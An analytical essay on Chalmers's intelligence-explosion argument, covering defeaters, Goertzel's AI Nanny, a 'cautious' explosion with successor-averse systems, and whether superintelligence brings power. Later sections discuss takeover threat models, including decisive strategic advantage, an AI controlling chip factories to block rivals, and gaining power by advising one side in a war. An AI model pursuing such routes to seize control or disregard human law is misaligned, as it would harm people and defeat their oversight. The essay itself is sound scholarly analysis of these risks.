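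Philosophy is harder to assess because people disagree about what counts as doing it well. The commentator Murray Shanahan imagined superintelligent beings who had moved beyond ordinary philosophical reflection. Chalmers noticed that they seemed to hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views Shanahan found most attractive, and joked that by the same reasoning they would certainly be dualists. He thought it more likely that they would have insights nobody has anticipated, and perhaps make progress on consciousness where humans can't. This assumes that philosophical ability grows with G, and if it did, people might struggle to recognise the result.

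World peace depends on what the parties to each conflict want. A brilliant mediator can find an agreement that nobody else has thought of, but can't make governments sign it if they prefer to fight. Better negotiating skill might therefore bring more peace in some conflicts but not in others.

On most views, being happy involves feeling something, so anyone who claims that happiness will explode along with G has to take a position on machine consciousness. Chalmers otherwise avoids this question by using a behavioural measure.

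In the 2019 conversation, Chalmers's working definition of intelligence was the ability to achieve a very wide range of goals. If G were intelligence in this sense, it would be much closer to many of the listed capacities, because a general ability to achieve goals would include some ability to do science or make weapons. But this would move the question about correlation from premise 2 to premise 1, which would then claim that this whole range of ability amplifies itself. That is harder to establish than the same claim about programming.

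### Is taking over the world a cognitive capacity?

Chalmers includes the ability to take over the world in his list of cognitive capacities without asking how far it is one. He does not raise the following criticism himself, but it arises from his definition of a parameter, which assigns a number to a system regardless of where the system is.

Two copies of the same AI program would get the same score on any cognitive test, even if one ran on a computer in a locked laboratory with no network connection and the other managed a multinational company's factories and bank accounts. But the second would be in a much better position to take over the world, and a number that depends only on the program can't reflect that difference.

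Chalmers could reply that both copies have the capacity, and that the one in the laboratory lacks reasonably favourable circumstances for using it. But then whether a system has the capacity depends on which circumstances count as reasonably favourable. Some ordinary people may already have the capacity to take over the world if those circumstances include command of the world's largest army and no organised opposition, whereas a system would need far more ability if they include only an internet connection and a small bank account. The claim that this capacity will explode therefore means little unless one specifies the circumstances.

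Cognitive ability can help a system improve its circumstances. A system that is good at persuasion, trading or breaking into computers could start with little and acquire money and access. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), says humans can transform the world because of abilities such as planning, learning and cooperating, which they use within the culture and technology they inherit and create. His account supports a strong link between cognition and power, but for humans acting collectively with tools that took many generations to accumulate. An AI system could learn much of what people know from their writings, but that would not give it their physical infrastructure, such as power stations.

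Taking over the world also depends on how capable one's opponents are, whereas a theorem gets no harder to prove when someone else can prove it too. If one system's strategic ability rises a hundredfold, it gains a large advantage over rivals whose abilities don't change, but it may gain none over rivals that improve by the same factor. In that case, G could track strategic ability perfectly without tracking the ability to win.

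The argument would be clearer if H were planning or persuasion, which are abilities of the system itself, and if resources, access and opponents were discussed separately. A critic could then accept that planning ability will explode but deny that any one system will be in a position to take over.

### Creating systems that have the missing ability

Chalmers notes that premise 2 needs the correlation to hold only within some type of system. If broadly trained systems got better at science as they got better at designing AI, while narrow programs did not, the argument could be restricted to broadly trained systems. But the same type must also satisfy premise 1. If the narrow programs improved faster, developers who wanted only better AI design might choose them, and scientific ability might not grow.

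Chalmers also allows that G and H might amplify each other. For instance, design ability alone might stop improving for lack of scientific understanding, but high levels of both might lead to significantly higher levels of each.

His second observation covers cases in which G doesn't track H at all. He argues that it is enough for G to track H′, the capacity to create systems with H. The people who built AlphaZero, for example, couldn't play Go at its level, but they could create a system that did. Chalmers's own example is happiness. A better designer of AI probably won't be happier, but it may well be better at creating happy systems. Happiness could then explode, either in the main series of designers or in offshoots they create.

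This fallback helps if the designers lack an ability that other systems could have, but not if H has a ceiling that applies to all systems. It also depends on motivation. Chalmers says that the designers must choose to use their capacity to create happy systems, and a machine could have that capacity without ever using it. The direct version has no such condition, because H grows with G whether or not anyone wants it to.

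Chalmers calls the extent to which cognitive capacities will correlate "a substantive open question". He suspects that enough of them will correlate to make any explosion an interesting one, but he offers no measurements. This claim is modest enough to accept easily. People already value programming ability, so if G is programming ability, an explosion in G would be interesting even if no other ability grew with it. But the claim doesn't establish whether machines will become better at specific tasks such as curing diseases or making weapons.

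### Measures that humans design

According to Chalmers, Dennett's *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (2012) contains only one concrete objection to the argument, which is about measurement. Dennett thinks any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. For example, a navigation test that consisted of reading maps would rank most people above a homing pigeon.

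Chalmers answers that a human-centred measure will at least capture something humans care about, so if the argument is sound on that measure, its conclusion is still enormously significant. He says the argument may also work on a less human-centred measure that humans didn't devise, and adds that Dennett gives no reason to reject any of the premises.

The first answer works well for H, which is by definition something we care about. It works less well for G, which has to be a capacity that really does amplify itself, not just one that interests us. If we measure design ability with tests made for human engineers, a machine might score higher and higher without getting better at designing machines. The second answer is only that another measure may work, and it doesn't identify one. Dennett's objection therefore makes premise 1 harder to test, but it doesn't refute any of the premises.

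Hutter imagined an advanced virtual world that looks like random noise to humans watching from outside, and asked what an intelligence explosion inside it could mean to them. Chalmers replied that even an explosion directed inwards would probably affect the outside world. If so, the people outside could choose an H that measures those effects, even if they didn't know how to measure the minds that produced them.

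## Telling motivational defeaters from situational ones

Only some of the reasons people give for thinking that superintelligence will never arrive count against Chalmers's argument. Chalmers describes structural obstacles, which prevent self-amplification, and correlation obstacles, which remove the link to other capacities. He also describes manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, where the capacities exist but nobody uses them.

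### A procedure for sorting obstacles

It helps to begin with an ideal case. Suppose that everyone who is able to build the next system wants to build it, and has as much time, money and equipment as one could reasonably expect. Then ask four questions about the proposed obstacle:

1. Could people still build AI, and could each system still build a better one? If not, the obstacle is structural.
2. Would the capacities we care about still grow? If not, it is a correlation obstacle.
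3. If the answer to both questions is yes, the obstacle is a defeater. Does it consist in someone's missing or contrary motivation, or in unfavourable circumstances?
4. Does it act on the way to AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++?

Whose motives matter depends on which step the defeater would block. Only people can decide whether to build the first AI, but an AI+ can decide whether to build its successor. The step also determines how long the obstacle has to last, because Chalmers allows centuries for AI and only decades for each later step. A fifty-year setback might barely affect whether AI arrives on time, but it might use up most of the time allowed between AI+ and AI++.

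| Proposed obstacle | What kind it is | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war destroys laboratories and chip factories | Situational defeater | Any step |
| Energy or computing power runs short | Usually a situational defeater, sometimes structural | Any step |
| Governments ban the research | Motivational defeater | Mainly before AI+ |
| An AI+ declines to build a successor | Motivational defeater | AI+ to AI++ |
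| An AI+ prevents others from building one | Motivational defeater | AI+ to AI++ |
| Each generation gains less than the one before, and progress levels off | Structural obstacle | AI+ to AI++ |
| Machines get better at programming but not at science | Correlation obstacle | Mainly AI+ to AI++ |

Disasters can happen early or late. Chalmers can't rule out a global war or a nanotechnological accident before AI+ exists, and he adds that artificial systems might themselves cause such a disaster. He also says an AI+ might decline to build a successor, either because its designers made it unwilling or because it may be intelligent enough to see that a successor would be against its interests.

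How to classify a ban is less clear than the table suggests. If the police close a researcher's laboratory, she may still want to build an AI, so from her point of view the obstacle is situational. Chalmers nevertheless counts active prevention by legal, financial or military means as motivational, presumably because it results from the preventers' motives. But a nuclear war also results from people's decisions, and he counts that as situational.

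Chalmers gives no rule for such cases, but a workable one is to ask what the motive is about. If a government bombs a data centre to stop an AI project, the defeater is motivational, but if the same data centre is destroyed in a war over territory, it is situational. The damage is identical, but predicting it takes different evidence. Predicting the first attack requires knowing what governments think about AI, which progress in AI can change, whereas a territorial war may have nothing to do with AI.

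### Why one country's ban may not be enough

Chalmers once discussed his argument with cadets and staff at West Point. Someone asked whether the military or another part of the US government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The group agreed that the government would not, since holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. The US government would see an American AI+ as risky but a Chinese one as far riskier. Chalmers thought an arms race might follow once governments understood what was at stake.

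This reasoning applies in Beijing as well as in Washington. Suppose each government would rather that neither built AI+ than that both raced to build it, but its worst outcome is to stop while the other continues. If neither can check on the other, both may race even though both would prefer that neither did. An agreement with reliable inspections could change that, so the argument counts much more against a ban by one country than against a joint one. The evidence is also slight, since it consists of one conversation about what the participants expected of their own government.

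Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who contributed to the symposium on Chalmers's paper, expected the same reaction. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) wrote that if the US stopped developing AI and other advanced technologies, China and Russia would most likely see an economic and political opportunity rather than an example to follow. He also doubted that government regulators could keep up with the technology. He proposed putting a machine in charge of prevention.

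### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel's "AI Nanny" would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a very large number of robots. Its designers would give it a fixed set of goals, including these:

- to prevent the development of technologies that threaten its work;
- to avoid changing its own goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence;
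- to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand;
- to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel's symposium article, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), presents the Nanny as one way Chalmers's motivational defeaters could come about. The Nanny would delay an intelligence explosion for 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary, while people worked out what kind of explosion they wanted. He also considers a Nanny that prevents an intelligence explosion forever.

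In Chalmers's terms, the Nanny is an AI+ but not an AI++. It would both decline to build a better version of itself, at least until the handover, and prevent others from building one. Two hundred years is much longer than the decades Chalmers allows between AI+ and AI++, so the Nanny would defeat the amplification premise's timetable. It might not defeat the conclusion, which allows a few centuries overall. If a Nanny took charge in 2100 and kept to its instructions, it would hand over to a more intelligent system by 2300.

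Goertzel accepted that installing a Nanny would need something like a world government. Either one party would have to impose it on everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. He thought that cooperation would become easier once leaders saw the dangers more clearly. He answered the objection that someone might secretly build a more intelligent machine by comparing the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps.

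That comparison assumes that the Nanny's rivals are much less intelligent than it is, which Chalmers doubts. He expects a Nanny to be much harder to build than an ordinary AI system of equal intelligence. By the time its builders finish a Nanny at level *n*, someone else will probably have an ordinary system at level *n* + 1, which makes the Nanny obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any competitor might avoid this, but he finds it far from clear that people could coordinate one. A single breakaway project might also leave the world worse off than if nobody had attempted a Nanny. He still thinks the idea deserves serious consideration.

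Goertzel had argued that a Nanny would be significantly easier to build than a system that could be relied on to start a good intelligence explosion. He may be right, and Chalmers may also be right that a Nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI system. Chalmers's comparison matters more here, because a competitor in a hurry will build the ordinary system. But his reply assumes that the Nanny's builders would lose their lead by doing the extra work. Builders who were several generations ahead could stay ahead despite the delay, and a Nanny that already controlled the world's chip factories might hold off a slightly more intelligent rival.

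### Prinz and the predictable catastrophe

Prinz's case for a predictable defeater relies on the simulation argument of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to which advanced civilisations may run so many simulations of people like us that simulated people far outnumber unsimulated ones. As Chalmers presents it, Prinz's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If an intelligence explosion is likely, one has probably happened already.
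2. Superintelligent beings have then probably created many simulated people, and we are probably among them.
3. Our creators will probably destroy us before we reach AI++ and become a threat to them.
4. So a defeater will probably prevent an intelligence explosion in our world.

None of these steps conflicts with Chalmers's premises. Prinz's argument even requires an intelligence explosion to have happened somewhere, so that someone can run the simulation.

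Chalmers has some sympathy for Bostrom's argument but disputes line 3. He expects most simulations to go unobserved. Superintelligent scientists might run millions of simulated universes at once, leave them unattended, and collect statistics at the end. Simulated beings are most likely to affect the outside world when someone is watching them, so the creators would have little to fear from an unobserved simulation. They might also find other ways to prevent leaks.

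This is a fair reply to the claim that our creators would destroy us in self-defence. But they might stop a simulation for other reasons, such as the resources it uses. An intelligence explosion in a simulated world could also stall without anyone intervening. In his discussion of virtual worlds, Chalmers notes that the computer running such a world limits how intelligent the AI systems inside it can become.

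Chalmers describes Prinz's defeater as a catastrophe, which would make it situational. But it is motivational under the rule about what the motive concerns, because the creators would be acting to prevent AI++. The more ordinary catastrophes that Prinz mentions, such as disease and environmental destruction, are situational. They would count as defeaters only if they stopped progress for long enough. If a pandemic delayed all research by twenty years, Chalmers could still be right about the next few centuries.

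### A shortage of computing power

Chalmers lists resource limitations among the situational defeaters, although a shortage can also mean that nobody had the capacity. The line between a situational defeater and a lack of capacity is blurry, but he says in a footnote that where one draws it will not matter much for his purposes.

Whether an obstacle counts as a defeater or as a lack of capacity makes no difference to someone who only wants to know if superintelligence will arrive, but it can determine whether Chalmers's argument is sound. Suppose an AI+ has worked out how to build its successor, but doing so would take more computing power than exists in the world. If the shortage is a defeater, it doesn't refute the amplification premise, which only covers what happens without defeaters. If the shortage means the AI+ never had the capacity to build the successor, the premise is false and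 the argument fails.

Philosophers have distinguished general abilities from specific ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player without a racquet, miles from any court, has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability. She would have both if she were at the service line with a racquet and ball. The AI+ without enough chips resembles this player, so if "capacity" means a general ability, the shortage is a defeater.

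A general ability can still require favourable surroundings. Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal constitution, from wide ones, which also depend on its surroundings. If Chalmers's capacities were narrow, no shortage could count against his premise, and an AI+ could count as able to build a successor that needed more energy than the Sun produces. If they were wide and depended on every detail of the actual surroundings, even a brief power cut would remove the capacity, and no defeater would count as situational. Chalmers needs a capacity between these two, one that requires "reasonably favorable circumstances", but he doesn't say how much computing power is reasonable.

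One way to draw the line is to ask whether the supply fell or the need grew. If an earthquake destroys the factories that make the best chips, the supply of computing power falls below what anyone could reasonably expect, so the shortage is a defeater. Suppose instead that the supply doubles with every generation of AI, but designing and building each generation takes three times as much computing power as the last. If supply and need start out equal, then after ten generations the supply has grown 1,024 times and the need 59,049 times, so the next system needs about 58 times as much computing power as there is. No outside event caused this shortage. The supply grew normally but the task became too hard for it, as in Thorstad's examples of research with falling returns, so the shortage should count against the premise.

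Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and expects AI+ systems to find new ways of exploiting energy. He says much the same about money and other social resources. But he observes that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because resources are limited. Bacteria in a dish, for instance, multiply until their food is gone. A biologist would treat the limited food as part of the explanation of how bacterial populations grow, not as bad luck. If an intelligence explosion stopped for the same reason, it would be hard to excuse the failed premise by blaming unfavourable circumstances.

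### A system that could never want a successor

Chalmers suggests deliberately creating a motivational defeater, at least for a while. Developers could give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, then study these first systems before deciding whether to continue. The next generation could begin with the same aversion. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and warns that it is very far from foolproof.

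Such a system might have the capacity to build a successor but refuse to build one, or it might lack the capacity. A pacifist who is a good shot clearly has an ability that he refuses to use. A case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer is harder to classify. As Vetter and Jaster (2017) describe it in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, a man is so afraid of spiders that he can't bring himself even to try to touch one. If he tried, he would succeed, because he would try only if he no longer had the phobia. Vetter and Jaster still think he is unable to touch a spider.

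Lehrer's case is a counterexample to an old theory of ability, that someone can do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. Chalmers makes a weaker claim, that someone with a capacity will use it if motivation and circumstances allow. His principle is compatible with abilities failing temporarily. A drunken gymnast may be unable to do a handstand tonight, for example, but being drunk is an unfavourable circumstance. The principle also doesn't imply that everyone who would succeed if motivated has the capacity, so it leaves open whether the man with the phobia has the capacity to touch a spider.

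So the same question arises for an AI+ that can never bring itself to try to build a successor. If it resembles the pacifist, the defeater is motivational and the amplification premise survives. If it resembles the man with the phobia, it may have no capacity to build anything better, despite being more intelligent than its creator. In that case, the claim that greater intelligence brings a greater capacity to create intelligent systems is false for this system. The argument could still be sound for other systems, since Chalmers allows the premise to be restricted to a suitable class.

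Vetter and Jaster discuss two ways of handling such cases. Michael Fara holds that a thing can't be disposed to react to a condition that can't arise for it, so a rubber ball nailed to a wall is not disposed to bounce when dropped. On this view, the man with the phobia and the averse AI+ both lack the ability. Randolph Clarke objects that salt would then stop being soluble once sealed in an unbreakable container.

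According to Vihvelin, if a woman in a coma still has the bodily mechanisms for raising her arm, we may say in some contexts that she is able to raise it but unable to try, and in others that she is simply unable. Vetter and Jaster reply that, in an important sense of ability, working mechanisms are not enough, because the agent must also be able to start the action.

For Chalmers's purposes, an AI+ that is very good at designing AI probably has the capacity to build a successor, even if it can't want one. Such a system remains important because developers might copy it and train the copy to have different goals. A practical test is therefore whether changing only the system's goals would lead it to build a successor. If so, it has the capacity, and its aversion is a motivational defeater. If it would also have to learn how to design AI, it lacks the capacity.

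Safeguards outside the system's motives need slightly different treatment. Vetter and Jaster mention a live wire with a safety device that cuts the current as soon as anyone touches it. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, although it would lose that disposition at the moment of contact. Developers could similarly install a monitor that erased a system's design skills as soon as it began work on a successor. The system would have the capacity until then, so the monitor would count as active prevention, not as a lack of capacity.

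A lack of motivation can also look like a resource limitation. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen suggested that a lack of values might limit an intelligence explosion in this way and make it level off. According to Chalmers, Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, and Chalmers replied that an AI could have one. By Chalmers's classification, a system that lacks values because its environment is poor has a motivational defeater with a situational cause. Developers would have to improve the system's surroundings to overcome the defeater, even though the system stops because it lacks the motivation to act.

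### Why Chalmers expected motives to matter most

Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. He doesn't set out an argument for this, but his discussion suggests some reasons. He expects energy and other resources to last for many generations, which makes shortages less of a threat. He doesn't rule out disasters, but he doesn't say they are likely either. He describes several ways a motivational defeater could arise, including public reluctance, government prevention, unwilling machines and machines that stop other machines.

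Progress in AI could also make some of these defeaters more likely, because people may see more reason to delay or prevent an intelligence explosion as the case for one looks stronger. Chalmers thinks it possible that most people will become disinclined to create AI or AI+ as the event draws closer. His proposal for unwilling early systems is another way people might respond to the danger. By contrast, the approach of AI+ doesn't make a nuclear war more probable unless competition over AI causes the war.

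But Chalmers finds it "not obvious" that prevention could succeed indefinitely, and he expects financial, intellectual and military competition to push developers towards ignoring constraints. A ban has to hold year after year in every country that could build the system, while a disaster that ends civilisation has to happen only once. Unwillingness among machines may also fail to stop the process if a single willing AI+ is enough to continue it. His judgement that motives are the most likely defeater is therefore reasonable, but it is compatible with thinking that any particular ban will fail.

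Recent events give only a little evidence about this. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) described a two-week pause in part of the training of the company's latest models. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training again and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress.

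All of this concerns motivation, since the companies were able to continue and some chose not to. But a pause of weeks can't defeat a claim about decades. Even a pause with no end date would defeat it only if the pause lasted for decades and other developers either joined it or failed for other reasons. The pauses do show that a leading developer will sometimes stop even when stopping hurts it, but its plan to resume suggests that it still wanted to build more capable systems.

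### How the forecast depends on defeaters

To turn Chalmers's conditional conclusion into a forecast, a reader has to estimate the chance of avoiding each kind of defeater at each step. The figures in this table are invented to show how the calculation works. Each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and the last column treats the two kinds of defeater as independent.

| Step | No situational defeater | No motivational defeater | No defeater of either kind |
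|---|---|---|---|
| To AI | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| AI to AI+ | 95% | 90% | about 86% |
| AI+ to AI++ | 95% | 50% | about 48% |
| All three steps | about 81% | about 41% | about 33% |

If the reader is also 80% confident in the premises, the chance that they are true and no defeater occurs is about 26%. Removing every situational defeater would raise this to about 32%, while removing every motivational defeater would raise it to about 65%. The result is especially sensitive to the 50% in the third row, the chance that AI+ systems and the people around them will continue. Raising that figure to 90% gives a result of about 47%, and lowering it to 5% gives about 3%.

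The third row is also the hardest to estimate, because it covers many generations. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, 48 AI+ systems in a row would each have to build a successor before intelligence reached 100 times its starting level. If each generation had an independent 1.4% chance of a motivational defeater, the chance of getting through all 48 would be about 50%. At 5% per generation, it would be about 9%.

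But the generations may not be independent. If each system passed on its values to its successor, the first AI+ might in effect decide for all the rest. A reader who thinks an AI+ has a 5% chance of refusing to build a successor would then put the chance that the series continues at 95%, compared with 9% if every generation decides independently.

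## What the argument says about a superintelligence's power

If Chalmers's premises are true and no defeater occurs, superintelligence will arrive. None of the premises is about power, and Chalmers doesn't define the word. People often assume that a superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, meaning that it could get what it wanted even against determined resistance. Chalmers does make several claims about what superintelligent systems could do, but some are much better supported than others.

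| Claim | Support that Chalmers gives |
|---|---|
| There will be a system far more intelligent than any human, absent defeaters | The three numbered premises |
| There will be systems far better than humans at making weapons or taking over the world, absent defeaters | The premises about G and H, if that particular ability grows with design ability |
| AI++ will have an enormous impact on the world | None beyond the definition of AI++ |
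| An AI++'s values may largely determine what happens | A short example about scientific progress |
| A much more powerful AI system with different values would have little incentive to obey human law | None for the difference in power, which the claim assumes |
| AI+ systems will differ enormously in power from humans | None |

### What the premises entail

The premises entail that at least one system will be far more intelligent than people are today. They don't specify what the system owns, which machines it can operate, whose instructions it follows or how many systems like it exist. The conclusion would be true if one AI++ spent all its time answering mathematicians' questions, or if ten thousand AI++ systems worked for rival governments.

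Chalmers also compares AI++ with present-day humans, but a superintelligence would have to deal with the humans and AI systems that existed when it arrived. These might include its own predecessors if it came from the series of systems in the amplification argument. With gains of 10% per generation, the first AI++ would be far more intelligent than any human but only 10% more intelligent than the system that built it. Unless that older system had shut down or shared its goals, the new one would have to contend with a near equal.

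The comparison with a mouse is about intelligence, but it can also suggest that an AI++ would have the same power over people as people have over mice, which they trap, breed and experiment on. Nick Bostrom begins a chapter of *Superintelligence* with a similar thought, that humans owe their dominant position to a slightly larger set of cognitive functions than other animals have. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of that chapter, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

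Davis has a point, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have very little control over them. Humans had roughly their present brains for tens of thousands of years before they had farms, guns or laboratories. An AI++ might acquire its own equivalents of these quickly, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### Abilities that depend on a correlation

Chalmers lists the abilities to create weapons and to take over the world among those that people care about but that may not grow with design ability. So even the claim that some system will be able to take over the world depends on the assumption that this ability grows with design ability.

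Bostrom (2009) uses a more demanding definition in *Superintelligence*, a short essay he wrote five years before his book of the same name. He defines a superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain, and he expects it to be extremely good at planning, persuasion and manipulation. A system that was brilliant at programming but poor at strategy would not qualify. This definition makes it easier to argue that a superintelligence would be powerful, but harder to show that one will exist, because it would have to be superhuman in all of these domains.

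Even if the ability to take over the world grows with design ability, it doesn't follow that any system will take over, even absent defeaters. A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, only stops intelligent systems from creating others. If an AI++ could take over the world but didn't want to, that would not be a defeater, and his conclusion would still be true.

Chalmers's more general principle about capacities, motivation and circumstances applies to taking over the world. But anyone who uses it to predict a takeover needs to show that the system will be motivated to take control and that its opponents won't be able to stop it, and his premises don't address either point.

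### What Chalmers asserts separately

Chalmers opens his discussion of how to influence the outcome by writing that AI++ "will have an enormous impact on the world". That is hard to dispute, but something can have an enormous impact without having power over anyone, as the printing press did in Europe. Superintelligent systems could likewise transform medicine and industry while people decided what to do with them. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Chalmers lists in his bibliography, predicts explosive progress in every scientific and technological field because a superintelligence would do research with superhuman efficiency. Such progress would have an enormous impact whether or not people remained in charge.

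Chalmers needs only this weak claim at that point in the paper. He is arguing that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion deserves careful thought, and a large impact of any kind is enough to support that conclusion.

He next comes closer to a claim about control, writing that what happens in a world with AI++ "may be largely determined by what an AI++ values". His example is scientific progress. If people build AI systems that value it, those systems will naturally build successors that value it too, and we can expect such capable successors to make a great deal of progress. But hardly anyone would try to stop an AI++ from making scientific discoveries. If it wanted land that people were living on, its values would determine what happened only if it could overcome their resistance.

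Chalmers also writes "an AI++" rather than "the AI++", which leaves open that there could be more than one. His use of "may" allows for the possibility that three superintelligent systems would want different things and might compromise or go to war, perhaps without any of them getting what it valued.

Chalmers compares people with ants in a footnote about Robin Hanson's view that AI systems should above all obey the law. He answers that if an AI system is much more powerful than people and has sufficiently different values, "its own laws may not protect us any better than our laws protect ants". This claim assumes a great difference in power, so it gives no reason to expect one.

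The comparison with ants also shows that far greater power does not guarantee complete control. People can destroy almost any ants' nest they find, but they have never come close to controlling the world's ants, and they often fail to get rid of an invasive species. Human laws come from large societies rather than from one exceptionally clever person, so the comparison fits a future run by many AI systems together at least as well as one run by a single system.

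Two years later, again in answer to Hanson, Chalmers referred to "the enormous differences in power between AI+ systems and humans". This is a strong claim, because by definition an AI+ system need only be more intelligent than the most intelligent human. A person slightly cleverer than anyone alive would not be enormously more powerful than everyone else. Chalmers may have been thinking of large numbers of AI+ systems running at very high speed, since the same article compares hundreds of human geniuses with a machine that did the work of the Manhattan Project in one second.

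Even that machine would face some of the Manhattan Project's limitations. The project employed over 100,000 people, most of whom built or ran plants such as those that produced uranium and plutonium. A fast enough mind might design the bomb in a second but would still have to obtain the plutonium.

In the same reply to Hanson, Chalmers cites what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones as a reason to doubt that AI systems would respect existing laws. The invaders had better weapons, carried diseases to which the local population had no immunity, and found local allies, but they were not more intelligent than the people they conquered. Intelligence therefore did not cause the dangerous difference in power in his example.

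### The first AI+ and its rivals

Chalmers comes closest to discussing a struggle between AI systems at the end of his section on obstacles. He imagines a supporter of the intelligence explosion arguing that motivational defeaters are easy to overcome, because a single AI+ that greatly values creating still more intelligent systems would make an explosion inevitable. Chalmers answers that this may well be correct if that system is the first AI+. If it isn't, other AI+ systems may control it and block the path to AI++.

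His answer about the first AI+ makes the explosion inevitable only if people are unable or unwilling to stop the eager system, or too slow to do so. The first AI+ would share the world with billions of humans and their governments and armies. Just before this passage, Chalmers allows that people might actively prevent the development of AI+, but he mentions only other AI+ systems as possible controllers of one that already exists.

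The definition of AI+ doesn't imply that people would be unable to stop it, but its speed might. If the system needed only days to build a successor and its successors were faster still, governments might not react in time. But Chalmers's official timetable allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, which would give them plenty of time. "Inevitable" is also too strong, because an AI+ that is eager to build a successor removes only one kind of defeater. A war or a shortage of chips could still end the series, and each successor would have to be eager too.

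An AI+ that people can't restrain may still be unable to overpower other AI+ systems, since they might be able to control it. Whether they do depends on what they want. They may leave it alone if they are indifferent to new systems. If they want to build successors themselves, they have no reason to stop an intelligence explosion as such, although they may want to stop a competitor from leading it.

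Chalmers doesn't explain why being first should matter. An AI+ that was first by a day would face rivals before it had built anything. A longer lead might let it create several successors or gain control of the factories that make advanced chips, and it could then prevent others from catching up. The advantage of being first therefore depends on how long the lead lasts and how quickly the system can act.

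This is also in some tension with Chalmers's later reply to Ben Goertzel, in which he expects an ordinary AI system one level higher to make the AI Nanny obsolete. If a gain of one level is enough to defeat a controller, established AI+ systems might be unable to restrain an eager newcomer that was slightly more intelligent than they were. Both views could still be right, because a group of established systems that controlled most of the world's computing power might hold back a newcomer that a single Nanny could not. But then numbers and resources would matter as well as intelligence. Chalmers says only that these questions depend on the motivations and capacities of future systems, which are hard to predict.

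### Comparison with a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's 2014 book named the kind of power that many readers associate with superintelligence a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarizes it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the situation. A technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

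Whether a system is an AI++ depends on how its intelligence compares with that of present-day humans. To have a decisive strategic advantage, it must be far more powerful than everyone who might oppose it, including other AI systems. Ten equally matched AI++ systems might therefore all lack a decisive advantage, and a much less intelligent system might have one if its owners already had overwhelming weapons.

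Bostrom separates having such an advantage from using it to form a "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. The idea was in print before Chalmers wrote his paper, but his bibliography includes three other papers by Bostrom and not this one.

An argument that superintelligence leads to a decisive advantage has to explain how a system would gain control. Bostrom explains this in a separate part of his book. *The Central Argument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, has a box for a takeover argument, which says that a superintelligent system is likely to bring all the Earth's resources under its control. Other boxes contain claims about the system's abilities and goals. Chalmers has no takeover argument. He lists taking over the world as a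 capacity but doesn't describe how a system would do it.

The size of the leading project's advantage also matters. As Grace reports, Bostrom found that the leaders in some past technological races were a few months to a few years ahead. He argued that such a lead could become decisive if progress accelerated, because a project that started only slightly later might still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence.

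Chalmers's own examples show how much depends on this. Imagine two identical projects that start five months apart, each gaining 10% per generation:

- If every generation takes seven months, the leader passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations, or nearly 29 years. The rival has then completed 48 generations, so the leader is only 10% more intelligent.
- If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion, the leader completes 49 generations in just under four years. The rival has then completed only three and is about 33% above its starting level. The leader is about 80 times as intelligent.

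Computers can't double in speed 49 times in four years, so the second case is extreme. Chalmers's premises are still true in both cases. They imply a huge gap between AI++ and humans, but they imply nothing definite about the gap between the two projects.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a short dissent to Grace's post, doubted that one project would pull so far ahead. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with an advantage will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the advantage is enormous. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

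In the discussion under the post, a reader called this requirement too strong, because a project could steal resources or aim to control only a small part of the economy, such as the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the project only a modest share of world output, and that after a thousandfold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that other people were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to be robbed by it. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. So Christiano and Bostrom disagree mainly about how likely such a sudden change is, and Chalmers's time limits are too loose to settle that question.

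Another reader cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as cases where a few hundred men defeated millions. Others pointed out that disease and large numbers of local rebels had helped the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could find human allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war and ending up in charge. This reasonably answers the objection about allies and describes a possible route to power without an army of robots. But the outcome would then also depend on whether people are divided, which no measure of intelligence captures.

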